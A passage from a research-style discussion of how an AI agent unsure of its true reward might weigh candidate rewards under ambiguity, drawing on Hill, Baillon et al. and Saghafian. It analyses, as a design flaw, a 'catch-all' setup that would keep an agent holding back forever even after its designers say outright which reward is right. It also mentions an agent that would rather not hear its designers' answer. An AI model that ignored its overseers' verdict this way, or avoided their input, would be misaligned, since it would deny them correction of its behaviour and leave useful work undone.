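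Hill argues for the maxim partly by criticizing standard models with a single prior set, which require someone to bet at the same odds whatever the stakes. If an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black, a person might refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, and a person who bets this way never accepts a combination of bets that guarantees a loss.

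Raising alpha with the stakes could in many cases produce the same choices as enlarging the set of candidates. But if the set is enlarged, the designer can say which beliefs the agent has stopped relying on. Enlarging the set can also make more comparisons controversial, so an agent that consults its designers about controversial comparisons would consult them more often when more is at stake. Raising alpha would not change how often it consults them.

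#### Doubts about the list

Perhaps the most serious worry is that the right reward was never on the list, or that faulty evidence has ruled it out. If the agent eliminates Candidates 2 and 3, it chooses Bold at every alpha, including 1, because no surviving candidate gives Bold a low value. Raising alpha as the list shrinks would therefore not protect against a mistake in the list when the list is shortest, which is when a mistake matters most.

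The designer could instead add a catch-all candidate, "none of the above", which values Hold back at 40 and every other policy at 0, and which evidence can never exclude. Alpha then still matters when only Candidate 1 and the catch-all remain, since the agent chooses Bold below an alpha of 0.6 and Hold back above it. But because the catch-all always remains, an agent with an alpha of 0.7 will hold back forever, even if the designers say outright that Candidate 1 is right. Hill's rule is less drastic, since it reopens the set of candidates only when evidence contradicts what the agent believed.

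### Learning in people and in a sequential model

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, tested how people's attitudes change with information by asking 64 finance students to price options on newly listed stocks. The options paid up to €20 depending on how the stock's price moved on the 21st trading day. The students saw no price history for some stocks, a week for others and a month for the rest.

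Baillon and colleagues measured insensitivity to likelihood, which plays the role of δ, and an index of pessimism. Median insensitivity fell from 0.32 with no history to 0.19 with a month of it, contrary to the updating formulas in which δ grows with data. The pessimism index stayed close to zero and was fairly stable for each person, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between conditions. This stability seems to support a constant attitude.

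The same data look different when expressed as alpha, which equals one half plus the pessimism index divided by twice δ. If the index stays the same and δ falls, alpha moves further from one half. The estimated alpha was 0.39 with no history, about 0.26 after a week and about 0.23 after a month, so on this measure the students became more optimistic. When the analysis included people whose prices failed a basic consistency check, the drop after a month was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Baillon and colleagues interpreted the main estimates as support for optimistic updating, but could not reject a constant alpha in the larger sample.

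Whether the students' attitude stayed constant therefore depends on whether it is measured by the index or by alpha. A pessimist with a stable index of 0.1 would have an alpha of 0.6 when δ is 0.5 and 0.7 when δ has fallen to 0.25. An AI agent that copied such a person would have to raise its alpha as it learned, even though the person had become no more averse to ambiguity as measured by the index. The experiment used small stakes and mostly neutral or slightly optimistic people, so it is a poor guide to how a cautious agent should behave, but it does show that an instruction to keep the agent's attitude constant needs to specify which measure to hold constant.

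Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, modeled agents that use a fixed alpha over many decisions. These agents can't see the true state of their environment and don't know exactly how it changes, like a central bank that adjusts inflation to control unemployment. They update their beliefs as observations arrive and use alpha, called the "pessimism factor", to weigh the worst and best models. In a numerical experiment, an intermediate alpha lost less reward than either extreme, and values close to the best one led to equivalent policies. So a designer in this setting could use a fixed alpha without getting it exactly right.

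Saghafian also found that under ambiguity, when there are several models, the function relating an agent's beliefs to the reward it can expect may not be convex. The function is convex when the transition probabilities are known, which implies that free information never lowers the expected reward. The possible loss of convexity fits the earlier example of an agent that would rather not hear its designers' answer. Saghafian gives conditions under which the function is still convex and two ways to guarantee dynamic consistency. As in the transplant study, though, all the models share one reward function, so the results may not carry over to candidate rewards.
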